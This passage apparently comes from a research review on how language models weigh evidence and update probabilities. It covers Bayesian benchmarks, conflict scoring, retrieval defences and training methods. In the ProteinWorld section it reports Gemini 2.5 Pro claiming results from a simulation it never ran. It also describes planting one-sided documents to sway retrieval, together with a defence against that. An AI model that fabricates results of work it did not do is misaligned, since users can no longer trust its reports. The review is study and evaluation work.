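| An event and its opposite total 100% | China will, or will not, blockade or quarantine Taiwan before September 2026 | 35% and 88% |
| A stricter condition is no more likely | Russia will control at least 70%, or at least 75%, of Donbas at the end of October 2026 | 60% and 80% |
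| Rewording an event changes nothing | Conflict between India and Pakistan will cause at least 1,000 deaths, or a death toll in four figures, before 2027 | 3% and 10% |

Someone who accepted the Taiwan probabilities would pay $1.23 for two bets that together return exactly $1.

Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemma-4-31B and Qwen-2.5-32B violated most of the rules in more than half of the scenarios when the questions came in separate conversations. When the questions came in one conversation, Gemini's rate fell to 10% and Gemma's to one scenario in 30. The high rates may overstate the inconsistency because any discrepancy counted, however small, and the models' answers varied randomly. Two supposedly equivalent questions also differed in whether courts would "block" or "strike down" a rule, although a court can block a rule temporarily without striking it down.

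These results make the implied likelihood ratio harder to measure reliably. If a researcher asks for the probabilities before and after the evidence in separate conversations, part of the difference may come from inconsistency unrelated to the evidence. Asking for both in one conversation reduces this inconsistency, but the model can then see its first answer and adjust the second to fit. It is safest to use both methods and compare the results.

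Filbry and colleagues built ProteinWorld, a set of invented worlds in which a model has to identify a protein from measurements. The prompt contains the prior and every probability distribution, so the correct answer can be calculated with Bayes' rule. The main tests used five worlds with eight proteins each. In a smaller example with four proteins that started out equally likely, one measurement left only two plausible candidates. Their correct probabilities were 96.7% and 3.3%, a ratio of about 29. Gemma-4-31B without reasoning answered 64.3% and 35.7%, a ratio of 1.8. It identified the more likely protein but gave the measurement far too little weight. With reasoning turned on, it gave exactly the correct probabilities.

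The researchers measured such errors by KL divergence, the average of ln(p/q) across the hypotheses, weighted by p, where p is the correct probability of a hypothesis and q is the probability the model gives it. It is zero for a perfect match and about 0.32 for Gemma's answer without reasoning. It becomes very large when a model gives almost no probability to a hypothesis that is still plausible.

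Filbry and colleagues also used 20 Questions, in which the model had to identify an animal. No reference source gives the probability of a "yes" for every animal and question, so they compared each model's probabilities with the results of applying Bayes' rule to the model's own estimates. This tests consistency, so a model with mistaken beliefs about animals could pass.

All five models tested without reasoning drifted far from the Bayesian answer in both settings after a few pieces of evidence. This also hurt their performance on the task, where their probability for the true answer fell more than 30 percentage points behind an ideal Bayesian agent's, and some weaker models almost never identified the animal. The ideal agent also chose its own experiments, so the gap reflects both poorer choices of experiment and poor updating.

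Reasoning removed most of the error in the three models that supported it. They came close to the correct answer in the simple version of ProteinWorld regardless of the number of experiments, and Gemma-4-31B stayed mostly consistent for up to ten questions about animals. The three models still did badly in a harder version of ProteinWorld, where finding the answer requires a computer simulation. The table shows Gemini 2.5 Pro's answers to one hard problem.

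| Protein | Correct | Reasoning only | Told not to simulate | Reasoning and code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chronocortin | 36.0% | 10.2% | 54.6% | 37.2% |
| Glycorectin | 21.6% | 0.8% | 45.4% | 21.4% |
| Luminase | 16.2% | 4.3% | 0.0% | 14.8% |
| Somatoplexin | 26.1% | 84.7% | 0.0% | 26.6% |

Using reasoning alone, Gemini correctly identified the need for a simulation, but then reported results from one it had never run. When the prompt prohibited simulation, it assigned zero probability to two proteins that together had a 42% chance of being correct. Under Bayes' rule, no later evidence could raise those probabilities. Once Gemini could run code, it wrote a suitable simulation and gave nearly correct answers.

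The positive results are strong evidence that current models can apply Bayes' rule when they have the necessary numbers and tools. They are weaker evidence of how well models handle questions such as whether the capsule works, because nobody tells the model how likely thirty testimonials would be if it didn't work.

### Bayesian on average, but not in a single run?

A Bayesian's prediction doesn't depend on the order of examples if that order carries no information. Language models' predictions often do, so the models can't be exact Bayesians. Chlon, Khamis and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs are Bayesian in Expectation, Not Realization*, accept this but argue that it is more useful to ask how much the order effects reduce accuracy.

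Their main theorem concerns a model that makes a prediction from each of several orderings. It states that

average error of the single predictions = error of the averaged prediction + cost of using only one order,

where KL divergence from the Bayesian answer measures the error. The cost is never negative, and it is zero only if every order gives the same prediction.

For the two studies with ratios of 16 and 1/4, the correct answer was 80%, and the model with w at 0.5 answered 50% in one order and 89% in the other. Those answers have errors of 0.193 and 0.033, for an average of 0.113. Averaging the two answers gives a prediction of 69%, with an error of 0.028, so using only one order adds 0.085 to the error on average.

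The averaged prediction is better than a typical single one, but it is still 11 points too low. The theorem holds for any set of predictions, including those of a model that always answers 50%, so it doesn't imply that averaging produces the Bayesian answer. Finding out whether a model is close to Bayesian on average requires measurements.

Chlon and colleagues had two Qwen2.5 models predict the next symbol in random sequences of zeros and ones. After 256 symbols, the models' predictions required only 0.020 and 0.011 bits more than the Bayesian ones, compared with the one bit needed to record a fair coin toss. But with that many symbols, using the observed frequencies gives almost the same predictions as the Bayesian method. Shorter sequences distinguish the two methods better. On those, the models' averaged predictions were closer to the Bayesian answer than to the raw frequencies, which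 give zero probability to any symbol that hasn't appeared yet. They were about equally close to a rule that adds one to every count, which is itself Bayesian with a flat prior.

The argument assumes that rearranging the material leaves the task unchanged. That is reasonable for coin tosses or other independent trials, but not for a conversation in which a later message corrects an earlier one. The argument also requires a definite Bayesian answer for comparison, which the researchers had for random sequences but not for general knowledge questions.

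Averaging over orders can't remove an error that occurs in every order. On a set of 1,200 exam questions, Chlon and colleagues averaged one model's predictions over 16 orderings of the worked examples in the prompt. The averaged prediction was wrong on 359 questions, and on 319 of those the model had been wrong in every order. Similarly, a model that counts thirty testimonials as thirty independent findings will probably do so wherever the testimonials appear. Averaging is a good way to reduce noise, but the average still has to be compared with a correct ratio.

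### Scoring conflict in written answers

Most answers contain no probabilities, so researchers also need ways to score prose. *ConflictScore* measures whether an answer acknowledges disagreement among its source documents. A language model splits the answer into factual claims and checks every claim against every document, labelling the document as supporting, contradicting or irrelevant. A claim is in conflict if at least one document supports it and at least one contradicts it.

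There are two scores, and lower is better for both. ConflictScore-Count is the share of claims that are in conflict. ConflictScore-Ratio is the average, across claims, of

contradicting documents ÷ (supporting documents + contradicting documents).

A document that supports only part of a claim counts as supporting it. Answers therefore get credit for stating exceptions, because the documents that describe those exceptions count as support for the claim.

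To validate the method, the researchers assembled ConflictBench, a set of 2,293 examples from existing datasets of ambiguous questions, altered documents and divergent opinions. Gemini 3.5 Flash was 93% accurate at deciding whether a claim was in conflict. When it reported a conflict, it was right 98% of the time, and it found 90% of the real conflicts. The researchers examined 50 of the errors by hand and traced 28 to mistakes in the benchmark's labels.

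This is good evidence that the method can detect conflict, but it doesn't show that the scores measure how good an answer is. The researchers acknowledge that every document counts equally. With the capsule, this would produce perverse results if, for example, the sources were one sound trial that found no benefit and thirty testimonials.

| Claim in the answer | Supporting | Contradicting | Ratio |
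|---|---|---|---|
| "The capsule does not relieve back pain." | 1 | 30 | 0.97 |
| "The capsule relieves back pain." | 30 | 1 | 0.03 |
| "Some evidence shows relief and some does not." | 31 | 0 | 0 |

The best-supported claim gets the worst score, and false balance gets a perfect one. Something similar happened in a real test where researchers gave conflict labels back to a model so it could revise its answers. The model had correctly answered that only importing and selling chewing gum are illegal in Singapore, but it changed its answer because several documents said chewing it was illegal too.

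Splitting an answer into claims can also distort the score. "The trial found no benefit, although some buyers report relief" might count as one qualified claim that every document supports, or as two claims that are each in conflict. The researchers suggest this as a possible reason that detailed instructions to attribute and hedge did little to improve the scores. With those instructions, the share of claims in conflict fell from 51% to 50% for GPT-5.4 Mini and rose from 54% to 56% for Qwen3-32B.

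ConflictScore is therefore most useful for finding claims that need a closer look. To measure weight, a judge would also have to grade how strong each document's evidence is and check whether the answer's conclusion follows the stronger evidence.

### A proposed test for framework mixing

Nobody seems to have done the study of framework mixing suggested earlier, so the following design is a proposal. In *StatLLaMA* (2026), experts reviewed open-ended answers about p-values and confidence intervals, but only qualitatively.

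Each model would receive the same trial result in different forms and answer the same question each time, "How likely is it that the capsule has any effect on pain?" This table lists forms that could be used for the result of the 100-person trial. The Bayes factor of 1.9 assumes that, if there is an effect, its size follows a normal distribution centred on zero with a standard deviation of 2 points.

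| Result given | Step that mixes frameworks | Valid statement |
|---|---|---|
| p = 0.046 | "So there is a 95.4% chance of an effect." | "If there were no effect, 4.6% of such trials would show a difference at least this large." |
| 95% confidence interval, 0.1 to 7.9 points | "So there is a 95% chance that the true benefit is in this range." | "In repeated trials, 95% of intervals calculated this way would contain the true benefit." |
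| Bayes factor of 1.9 for an effect | "So the result is not significant at the 5% level." | "The data multiply the odds of an effect by 1.9, which would turn even odds into a 66% chance." |

The question deliberately leaves out the prior needed to get the requested probability from the p-value or the interval. This tests whether a model notices the missing information or invents an answer. A second version would supply the prior and everything else needed for the calculation. A model that succeeds only on the second version can do the mathematics but doesn't recognise when it lacks the inputs.

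The trials should also include some where mixing frameworks leads to a badly wrong answer, such as the earlier trial of a million people. A model that interpreted that trial's p-value of 0.05 as a 95% chance of an effect would be far from the 6% that the Bayesian analysis gives.

At least two statisticians would mark every inference in each answer without knowing which model wrote it, and their agreement could then be measured. They should record framework mixing separately from other mistakes. *Claims, Designs, and Guarantees* (2026) lists both kinds, including reading a p-value as the probability of the null hypothesis, which mixes frameworks, and reading p > 0.05 as "no effect", which is an error within frequentist statistics. Treating a confidence interval as a credible interval shouldn't count as mixing if the answer states a flat prior that justifies it.

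The main result would be the number of invalid steps divided by the number of statistical conclusions, since longer answers can contain more errors. An answer that contains no conclusions has no invalid steps, so the markers would also record whether each answer gave the reader a useful interpretation. About 200 answers per form would give an 80% chance of detecting a difference between error rates of 10% and 20%.

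### What can distort the measurements

Small changes in wording can alter a stated probability. *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models* (2026) found that equivalent prompts changed models' confidence in the same answers by an average of 4 to 8 percentage points. If different wording could have changed a model's 20% prior to 14% or 26%, a later answer of 50% would imply a likelihood ratio anywhere from 2.8 to 6.1. Researchers should repeat the measurement with several wordings and average the changes in log odds.

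Coarse scales can hide small changes, as the grades for false balance did in Cheon's study of sceptical users. Measuring confidence by agreement between repeated answers is also coarse, since three answers can show only four levels of agreement. Unanimous agreement gives infinite odds, even though the answers can all share the same mistake. In the same analysis of self-reported confidence, all three extra answers matched the original wrong answer in four of the nine DeepSeek errors that the researchers examined.

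A model's stated probabilities may not match its choices. *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* (2026) tests whether stated beliefs account for a model's actions, and treats this as a separate question from whether those beliefs obey the rules of probability. If relief is worth $100 to a buyer and the capsule costs $20, buying it makes sense only if the chance of relief is above 20%. If a model states a 5% chance and still recommends buying it, the testimonials have influenced its advice in a way that its stated probability doesn't show. Varying the price would reveal the probability at which its advice changes. The history swap avoids this problem by measuring choices directly, though it misses smaller changes in confidence.

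Reasonable people may also disagree about the correct weight. The trial's ratio of 16 assumes that it was run properly. Suppose a sceptic thinks there is a 10% chance that something went wrong, in which case a positive result had a 50% chance whether or not the capsule works. The ratio is then (0.9 × 0.80 + 0.1 × 0.50)/(0.9 × 0.05 + 0.1 × 0.50), or about 8, and the trial should raise a 20% probability to 67% instead of 80%. A fair test would accept any answer from 67% to 80%. It would still count the model in the opening example as wrong, because 50% is too low even for the sceptic and no plausible doubt about the trial makes one selected testimonial equally strong evidence.

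## Ways to correct the weighting

A correction should reduce the weight a model gives to weak evidence without equally reducing the weight it gives to strong evidence. Suppose a model's answers imply a likelihood ratio of 4 for both a positive trial and a selected testimonial, when the correct ratios are 16 and about 1. A sceptical prompt might cut both ratios to 2. This would bring the testimonial's ratio closer to the correct value but move the trial's further away, and the model would still weigh the two equally.

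### Two prompting experiments

Pradhan and Goley tried to stop models from trusting impossible statistics from a source that disagreed with three others. They tested three instructions on six models. The first was general advice to think carefully and evaluate all sources critically. The second told the model to verify that each source's statistics were consistent. The third was a checklist of the exact checks needed, such as whether a confidence interval was too narrow. The checklist was deliberately unrealistic, because its writer has to know the flaw in advance.

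The table shows how far two of the models followed the dissenting source, from 0 (not at all) to 1 (completely), when its statistics were impossible and when they were valid.

| Model and statistics | No instruction | General advice | Verify statistics | Checklist |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5, impossible | 0.67 | 0.68 | 0.43 | 0.28 |
| Claude Opus 4.5, valid | 0.68 | 0.71 | 0.63 | 0.50 |
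| Qwen 32B, impossible | 0.24 | 0.22 | 0.20 | 0.36 |
| Qwen 32B, valid | 0.24 | 0.22 | 0.20 | 0.48 |

General advice did not help. The checklist cut Opus's trust in the impossible statistics by 0.39, but also cut its trust in the valid ones by 0.18. It raised Qwen's trust in both, which increased the influence of the source with impossible statistics by half.

Pradhan and Goley conclude that prompts produce blanket scepticism, but their figures are somewhat more encouraging. Under the checklist, the gap between scores for valid and impossible statistics widened in all six models, by 0.05 to 0.21. GPT-5.4 came closest to meeting the standard. Its score fell from 0.48 to 0.26 for impossible statistics but only from 0.58 to 0.54 for valid ones. A lower score for valid statistics isn't necessarily a mistake, because it is unclear how far one well-documented source should outweigh three others.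 However, even when given the exact checks, Opus moved more than a quarter of the way towards a source with impossible figures.

Noticing a flaw often did not change the answer. When Claude Sonnet 4.5 estimated customer retention, its written reasoning questioned the impossible interval in 29% of cases, and in about half of those it endorsed the source anyway. In one case it called an interval of 48.97% to 49.03% suspicious but still gave that source significant weight. It estimated 52% to 55%, although the other sources' estimates were near 82%.

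Zhang and colleagues had more success with prompts about sources' track records. They gave three Qwen models their 500 fictional cases in five forms. The first was the original, and the second added irrelevant text to control for length. The third restated the relevant facts in prose, including each source's record. The fourth organised the same facts as a ledger, and the fifth was the ledger plus a fixed rule for weighing evidence. The table shows the history-swap effect, which is how much a model's choices change, in percentage points, when two disagreeing sources exchange track records.

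| Model | Original | Facts restated | Ledger | Ledger and rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 1.0 | 25.6 | 25.2 | 64.4 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 4.6 | 13.6 | 17.8 | 65.0 |

The rule alone added 39.2 points in one model and 47.2 in the other. This meets the standard, because the effect grows only when a model moves towards whichever source has the better record, not when it distrusts both sources more. The correction is incomplete, though, because the effect should be 100 points if the two answers are equally likely beforehand.

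In the smaller Qwen3.5-9B, the effect never exceeded 0.6 points. The rule did make that model more responsive to whether reports came from separate original records, so it could use part of the advice. In the two larger models, the irrelevant text reduced text-order effects 73% and 64% as much as restating the facts did. Without that control, the whole improvement would have seemed to come from the restated facts.

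The two experiments probably had different results because Zhang and colleagues supplied the reliability information. Their prompts gave each source's record as a count, such as seven correct reports out of eight, and the larger models could already rank such records almost perfectly, so they only had to use what they knew. Pradhan and Goley's checklist named a calculation that the model had to do itself. For a retention rate of 75% among 2,400 customers, the standard error is √(0.75 × 0.25/2,400), or 0.9 percentage points, so a 95% interval should span about 3.5 points. A reported span of 0.06 points is nearly 60 times too narrow. The model had to work this out in the middle of another task and then decide how much to discount the source.

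Models had trouble finding some flaws even without the other task. For example, a permutation test that reshuffles the data 999 times can't produce a p-value below 0.001. When models reviewed a claim with a p-value below such a limit, they identified the problem at most 23% of the time. They also criticised every valid claim they reviewed, so telling them to be more critical would probably lower their trust in valid claims as well as flawed ones.

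This explanation fits other failures too. Giving models a table of evidence levels didn't help them answer questions from Cochrane reviews, and giving them the American Statistical Association's principles didn't reduce threshold thinking. In both cases the prompt supplied general principles and the model had to apply them. But the two prompting experiments also used different models, and one measured an estimate while the other measured a choice. A direct test would be to add the result of the check to Pradhan and Goley's prompt ("this interval is 58 times narrower than the sample allows") and see whether models then discount only the flawed source.

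### Choosing the evidence before the model reads it

Many systems search for documents and place them in the prompt before the model answers, a method called retrieval-augmented generation. Better selection at this stage could spare the model some of the weighing. Sun, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *META-RAG*, describe a system that does this for medical questions:

1. It retrieves 15 articles from PubMed whose titles, abstracts and subject headings resemble the question.
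2. It scores each article's reliability. The type of publication earns 1 to 7 points and a recent date up to one more. A language model then judges the methods, looking for problems such as missing data or a lack of blinding.
3. It turns each possible answer into a claim, and a language model labels every article as supporting, opposing or irrelevant to it. The system removes articles that add a lot of disagreement, unless their reliability score is above a cut-off.
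4. It scores how closely each study's patients, treatment and outcomes match the question, and multiplies this by the square of the reliability score. The highest-ranked articles go to the model that writes the answer.

Squaring the reliability score gives it a lot of influence. If two articles fit the patient equally well but have reliability scores of 7 and 2, the first gets about 12 times the ranking score of the second (49/4).

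Sun and colleagues tested the system on 5,000 medical exam questions with Qwen2.5 models of several sizes. The table shows the percentage of correct answers, using the best result from one to four articles.

| Model size | No articles | Random selection | META-RAG |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | 35.1 | 28.8 | 30.8 |
| 7 billion | 50.6 | 47.2 | 51.0 |
| 14 billion | 58.4 | 56.9 | 60.9 |
| 32 billion | 62.1 | 60.3 | 64.3 |

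Much of META-RAG's advantage over random selection comes from avoiding harm, since randomly selected articles made every model in the table perform worse than it did with no articles. With META-RAG, the largest model gained 2.3 points over answering from memory, and the smallest lost 4.3. Sun and colleagues report an improvement of up to 11.4 points, which matches the gap between META-RAG and random selection for Llama 3 on a set of 300 questions. Compared with no articles, Llama 3 gained 5.3 points.

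Removing the reliability scores lowered Llama 3's accuracy by 4.0 points, and removing the matching to the patient lowered it by 9.3 points. With only 300 questions these figures are rough, but they suggest that relevance contributed at least as much as reliability. The disagreement filter also has a weakness. Most articles don't report a standard error, so the system gives them all the same variance, and each effectively gets one vote. The filter is likely to remove a weak article that disagrees with the majority, but it keeps an equally weak one that agrees.

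### How balancing can create false balance

*Factual Yet One-Sided* addresses a different problem, in which someone plants true but one-sided documents where a search will find them. In the proposed defence, a small classifier labels each of the 20 highest-ranked documents as supporting, opposing or neutral on the question. The system then takes the top two supporting documents, two opposing and one neutral. If a category has too few documents, the system searches down to position 50, then fills any remaining places with the next documents in the ranking. It also adds an instruction to weigh the strongest evidence on each side "even-handedly".

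The researchers tested this on 210 contested questions of policy and ethics, using Claude Opus 4.8. A judge scored each answer +1 for support, 0 for neutral and −1 for opposition. These are the average scores when about 19% of the documents on each topic were planted.

| Planted documents | No defence | Instruction only | Selection only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supporting | +0.373 | +0.256 | +0.153 | +0.024 |
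| Opposing | −0.325 | −0.291 | +0.038 | +0.019 |

Selection produced most of the defence's effect, and the instruction alone had little effect. Four other models also moved back towards zero with the full defence. The full defence therefore seems to protect well against planted documents when a question has no accepted answer.

The same defence could do harm on a settled question of fact. Suppose someone asks whether the measles vaccine causes autism, and the top 20 documents are 17 reports of studies that found no link, two pages that claim a link and one neutral page. The system would pass on the neutral page, both pages that claim a link and only two of the 17 reports, so the model would receive equal numbers of documents for and against a link.

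The instruction sensibly asks for a balanced answer only "if the question is genuinely contested". However, the selection of documents has already removed the clearest sign that this question isn't contested. The model might still recognize this from its own knowledge, but the prompt also limits its answer to the retrieved documents.

The scoring would hide the damage because it treats an average of zero as ideal, which is reasonable for contested issues. On factual questions where the correct answer is "yes" 80% of the time, a perfectly accurate system would score +0.6, and a defence that moved the score to zero would appear to have removed a bias. The researchers tested only contested questions, so this is a prediction about how the method would behave on other questions.

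Selecting equal numbers of supporting and opposing documents also requires correct labels. For a question about electronic voting machines, the classifier labeled two documents as opposing because they criticized online voting, but both supported the machines. The selection that was meant to be balanced therefore contained four supporting documents and no opposing ones.

A safer version for factual questions would select documents by reliability and independence. It could still include the best opposing evidence, with a note of how much evidence the search found on each side. The model could be instructed to apply the same tests to both sides and state which has better support.

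### Letting code do the weighting

Another approach is to have the model read the studies and let fixed code combine them. The same inputs then always give the same result, and a reader can check the calculation.

Zhao, Zhang and Xu (2026), in *Eligibility-Aware Evidence Synthesis*, built a system called EligMeta that weights trials by how closely their patients match a target group. A language model writes rules that penalise differences from the target and converts each trial's entry criteria into structured data. Code adds up the penalties and turns them into a weight w for each trial. It then calculates

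pooled risk ratio = Σ(w × a × n₀/n) ÷ Σ(w × c × n₁/n),

where a and c are the numbers of patients with the outcome on the drug and on placebo, n₁ and n₀ are the sizes of those groups, and n is their total.

Zhao and colleagues applied this to vomiting in four trials of the cancer drug olaparib, with the pancreatic cancer trial as the target.

| Patients | Risk ratio | Penalty | Usual share of weight | New share |
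|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pancreatic cancer | 1.32 | 0 | 13.6% | 34.6% |
| Ovarian cancer, newly diagnosed | 2.74 | 2.8 | 31.7% | 20.5% |
| Ovarian cancer, relapsed (2014) | 2.25 | 1.8 | 23.2% | 24.4% |
| Ovarian cancer, relapsed (2017) | 1.95 | 2.8 | 31.5% | 20.4% |

The pooled risk ratio fell from 2.18 to 1.97. Because the penalties are visible, readers can criticize them, and the totals for two trials look wrong. The model set penalties of 0.9, 0.7, 0.6, 0.6 and 0.5, with the 0.9 for trials that required several earlier courses of platinum chemotherapy. The trial of newly diagnosed patients has a total of 2.8, which is possible only if it received the 0.9 penalty. The 2014 trial of relapsed patients has a total of 1.8, which is possible only if it did not. Correcting both totals would change the pooled ratio only slightly, to about 2.0, but the code would have applied a more serious mistake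 in the same way.

The confidence interval is harder to explain, because it narrowed from 1.71–2.79 to 1.76–2.20 even though the new weights shift influence towards the smallest trial, which should make the estimate less precise. Applying the usual variance formula to the published counts and the new weights gives an interval of roughly 1.5 to 2.6. Fixed code makes a calculation repeatable, but someone still has to check that the calculation is correct. Zhao and colleagues recommend having experts review the penalties and testing how much the results depend on them.

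*AUTOSYNTHESIS* (Taherinezhad, Maier and colleagues, 2026) automates more of the process by using language models to search for studies, judge whether they qualify and extract their results. Another model checks each extracted number against the article and removes any it can't find. Code then converts the results to a common scale and combines them.

Their main test was whether messages written by language models persuade people more than messages from human authors or other controls. The system pooled eight studies and estimated an effect of 0.143 standard deviations in favour of the models (interval 0.059 to 0.226). A published meta-analysis by human researchers had found 0.020. Taherinezhad and colleagues call this close agreement because the difference is below 0.20, but the system's interval excludes both zero and the human estimate. A reader could conclude from one analysis that language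 models have a small advantage and from the other that they have almost none.

Some of the difference may be legitimate, since the system included a study published after the human researchers had finished their search. But it also missed two of their seven studies and included one that measured which messages people preferred rather than which persuaded them. Later calculations can't correct errors in choosing which studies to include.

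The standard formulas can also bring back the problem they are supposed to solve. AutoSynthesis uses a random-effects model, which allows the true effect to vary between studies and gives each estimate a weight of 1/(s² + τ²), where s is the estimate's standard error and τ is the typical size of that variation. If two studies have standard errors of 0.05 and 0.20, weighting by precision alone gives the first study 16 times the weight of the second. With τ at 0.20, the first study gets less than twice the weight of the second. When results vary a lot, as they did here, small studies therefore count almost as much as large ones. The system also assesses each study's risk of bias, but it reports these judgements in a separate table and doesn't use them in the formula.

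The eight studies supplied 20 estimates, so there is a further risk of double counting. If errors in estimates from the same study have a correlation of 0.5, the 20 estimates carry about as much information as 11 independent ones. Treating them all as independent would make the interval too narrow.

### Training models to weigh evidence

Training could change how a model weighs evidence by default, whereas a developer has to apply prompts and filters to each question. One candidate is consistency training, which rewards a model for treating matching cases alike. In *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training*, Phan, Kim and colleagues (2026) used it to reduce political bias in Qwen3-14B, with about 500 prompts for each of two rewards.

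For the tone reward, a judge placed the model's answer on a scale between two sample answers on the same topic, one left-leaning and one right-leaning. Answers at the midpoint earned the most. The researchers multiplied this reward by a helpfulness score so that the model couldn't earn it by saying nothing definite. On other prompts, the model earned a reward for giving direct and substantial help, whichever side had asked.

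With a different model as judge, training raised consistency of tone from 20.9% to 61.5% and the helpfulness score from 51.6% to 95.1%. The model also improved from 82% to 98% on an existing test of even-handedness with quite different prompts. When Phan and colleagues instead gave Claude models Anthropic's published instructions on even-handedness, consistency of tone improved but helpfulness fell at about the same rate, a trade-off that training avoided.

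None of this tested how the model weighs evidence, and copying the method directly would be risky. Phan and colleagues acknowledge that the midpoint on an issue isn't necessarily the consensus. If the two sample answers were "the capsule works" and "the capsule does not work", the highest reward would go to an answer halfway between them, whatever the trial had found. A model could also be perfectly consistent by giving every piece of evidence equal weight. To teach weighting, training would have to include pairs of prompts that differ in the strength of the evidence and reward the model for answering them differently. For example, one prompt could report a positive result from a trial of 12 patients and the other the same result from a trial of 1,000.

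Researchers have also trained models to imitate a Bayesian reasoner, a program that calculates the correct probabilities for a task. *Bayesian Fine-tuning Yields Language Models that are as Bayesian as their Beliefs Allow* (2026) compares this with ordinary training on the true answers. The model trained on the program's outputs came close to Bayesian behaviour, closer than the model trained on the true answers.

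The Bayesian outputs might be more informative than the true answers. Suppose a treatment has an 80% chance of working after a positive trial. The true answer will be "works" in about eight of every ten such cases, and the model needs around 100 similar cases to estimate that percentage with a standard error of 4 points. The Bayesian program gives the 80% in a single example.

The two models also differed internally. The Bayesian-trained model represented quantities from Bayes' rule in its middle layers and used them, to some extent, in its recommendations. When the researchers swapped the two models' internal beliefs, part of the Bayesian-trained model's advantage moved with them. The training seems to have affected both the model's internal beliefs and whether they influenced its recommendations, which makes it relevant to the gap between recognition and influence.

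The quality of the teacher matters more than how well a student copies it. *Learning What to Ask and What to Believe* (2026) compared Bayesian teachers with an ordinary language model, Llama-3.1-70B, on tasks that involved asking questions to gather information. Llama succeeded in only 0.2% of episodes on a task about a hidden circuit and 7.8% on one about films. Yet its behaviour was so predictable that the students trained to imitate it had the lowest prediction error of all, so a developer who looked only at that error would have chosen the wrong teacher.

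It is unclear how far Bayesian training would transfer to weighing medical studies. A Bayesian program can calculate exact answers in an artificial task because the task's designers specify every probability. Nobody can do that for the capsule's testimonials, and a program that wrongly treated them as independent would teach the model learning from it to make the same mistake. Researchers could test transfer by training a model on tasks with known probabilities, then checking whether it also gives less weight to small trials and copied reports described in ordinary prose.

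### A template for answers

The template below is an untested proposal. It is similar to Zhang and colleagues' ledger with a weighting rule, but it adds the statistical framework and limits what each result can support. Its figures come from the earlier, invented trial of the capsule in 100 people.

| Evidence | Design and main weakness | Framework and result | Conclusion it permits |
|---|---|---|---|
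| Trial of 100 people | Random order of capsule and placebo; small | Frequentist: pain 4 points lower out of 100, 95% confidence interval 0.1 to 7.9, p = 0.046 | If the capsule had no effect, about 5% of such trials would show a difference at least this large. |
| The same trial, analysed again | Same data, so no additional evidence | Bayesian: 92% chance of some benefit, if large effects were improbable beforehand | Some benefit is likely under that assumption, but it is probably small. |
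| Testimonials on the sales page | Chosen by the seller; no comparison group | No statistical result | Some buyers reported relief. |

A model would then write its answer from the last column:

> "The capsule may reduce back pain slightly. In one small randomised trial, pain averaged 4 points lower on a 100-point scale with the capsule than with placebo, but the true benefit could be close to zero. If large effects were unlikely to begin with, a better estimate is about 2 points, which most people would hardly notice. The testimonials don't change this, because back pain often eases by itself and the seller chose which ones to publish. A larger trial would give a clearer answer."

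The second row keeps a reader from counting one trial twice just because it appears with two analyses. The table includes the testimonials, but they do not affect the estimate.

Researchers could compare the template with irrelevant text of the same length, since added text alone changed some models' choices. They should also vary the strength of the trial while keeping its result the same, to see whether the model's conclusion changes when it should. A person would fill in the column on design and weaknesses in half the cases, and the model would in the other half. If the template worked only when a person filled it in, the model would still be unable to judge the studies for itself.
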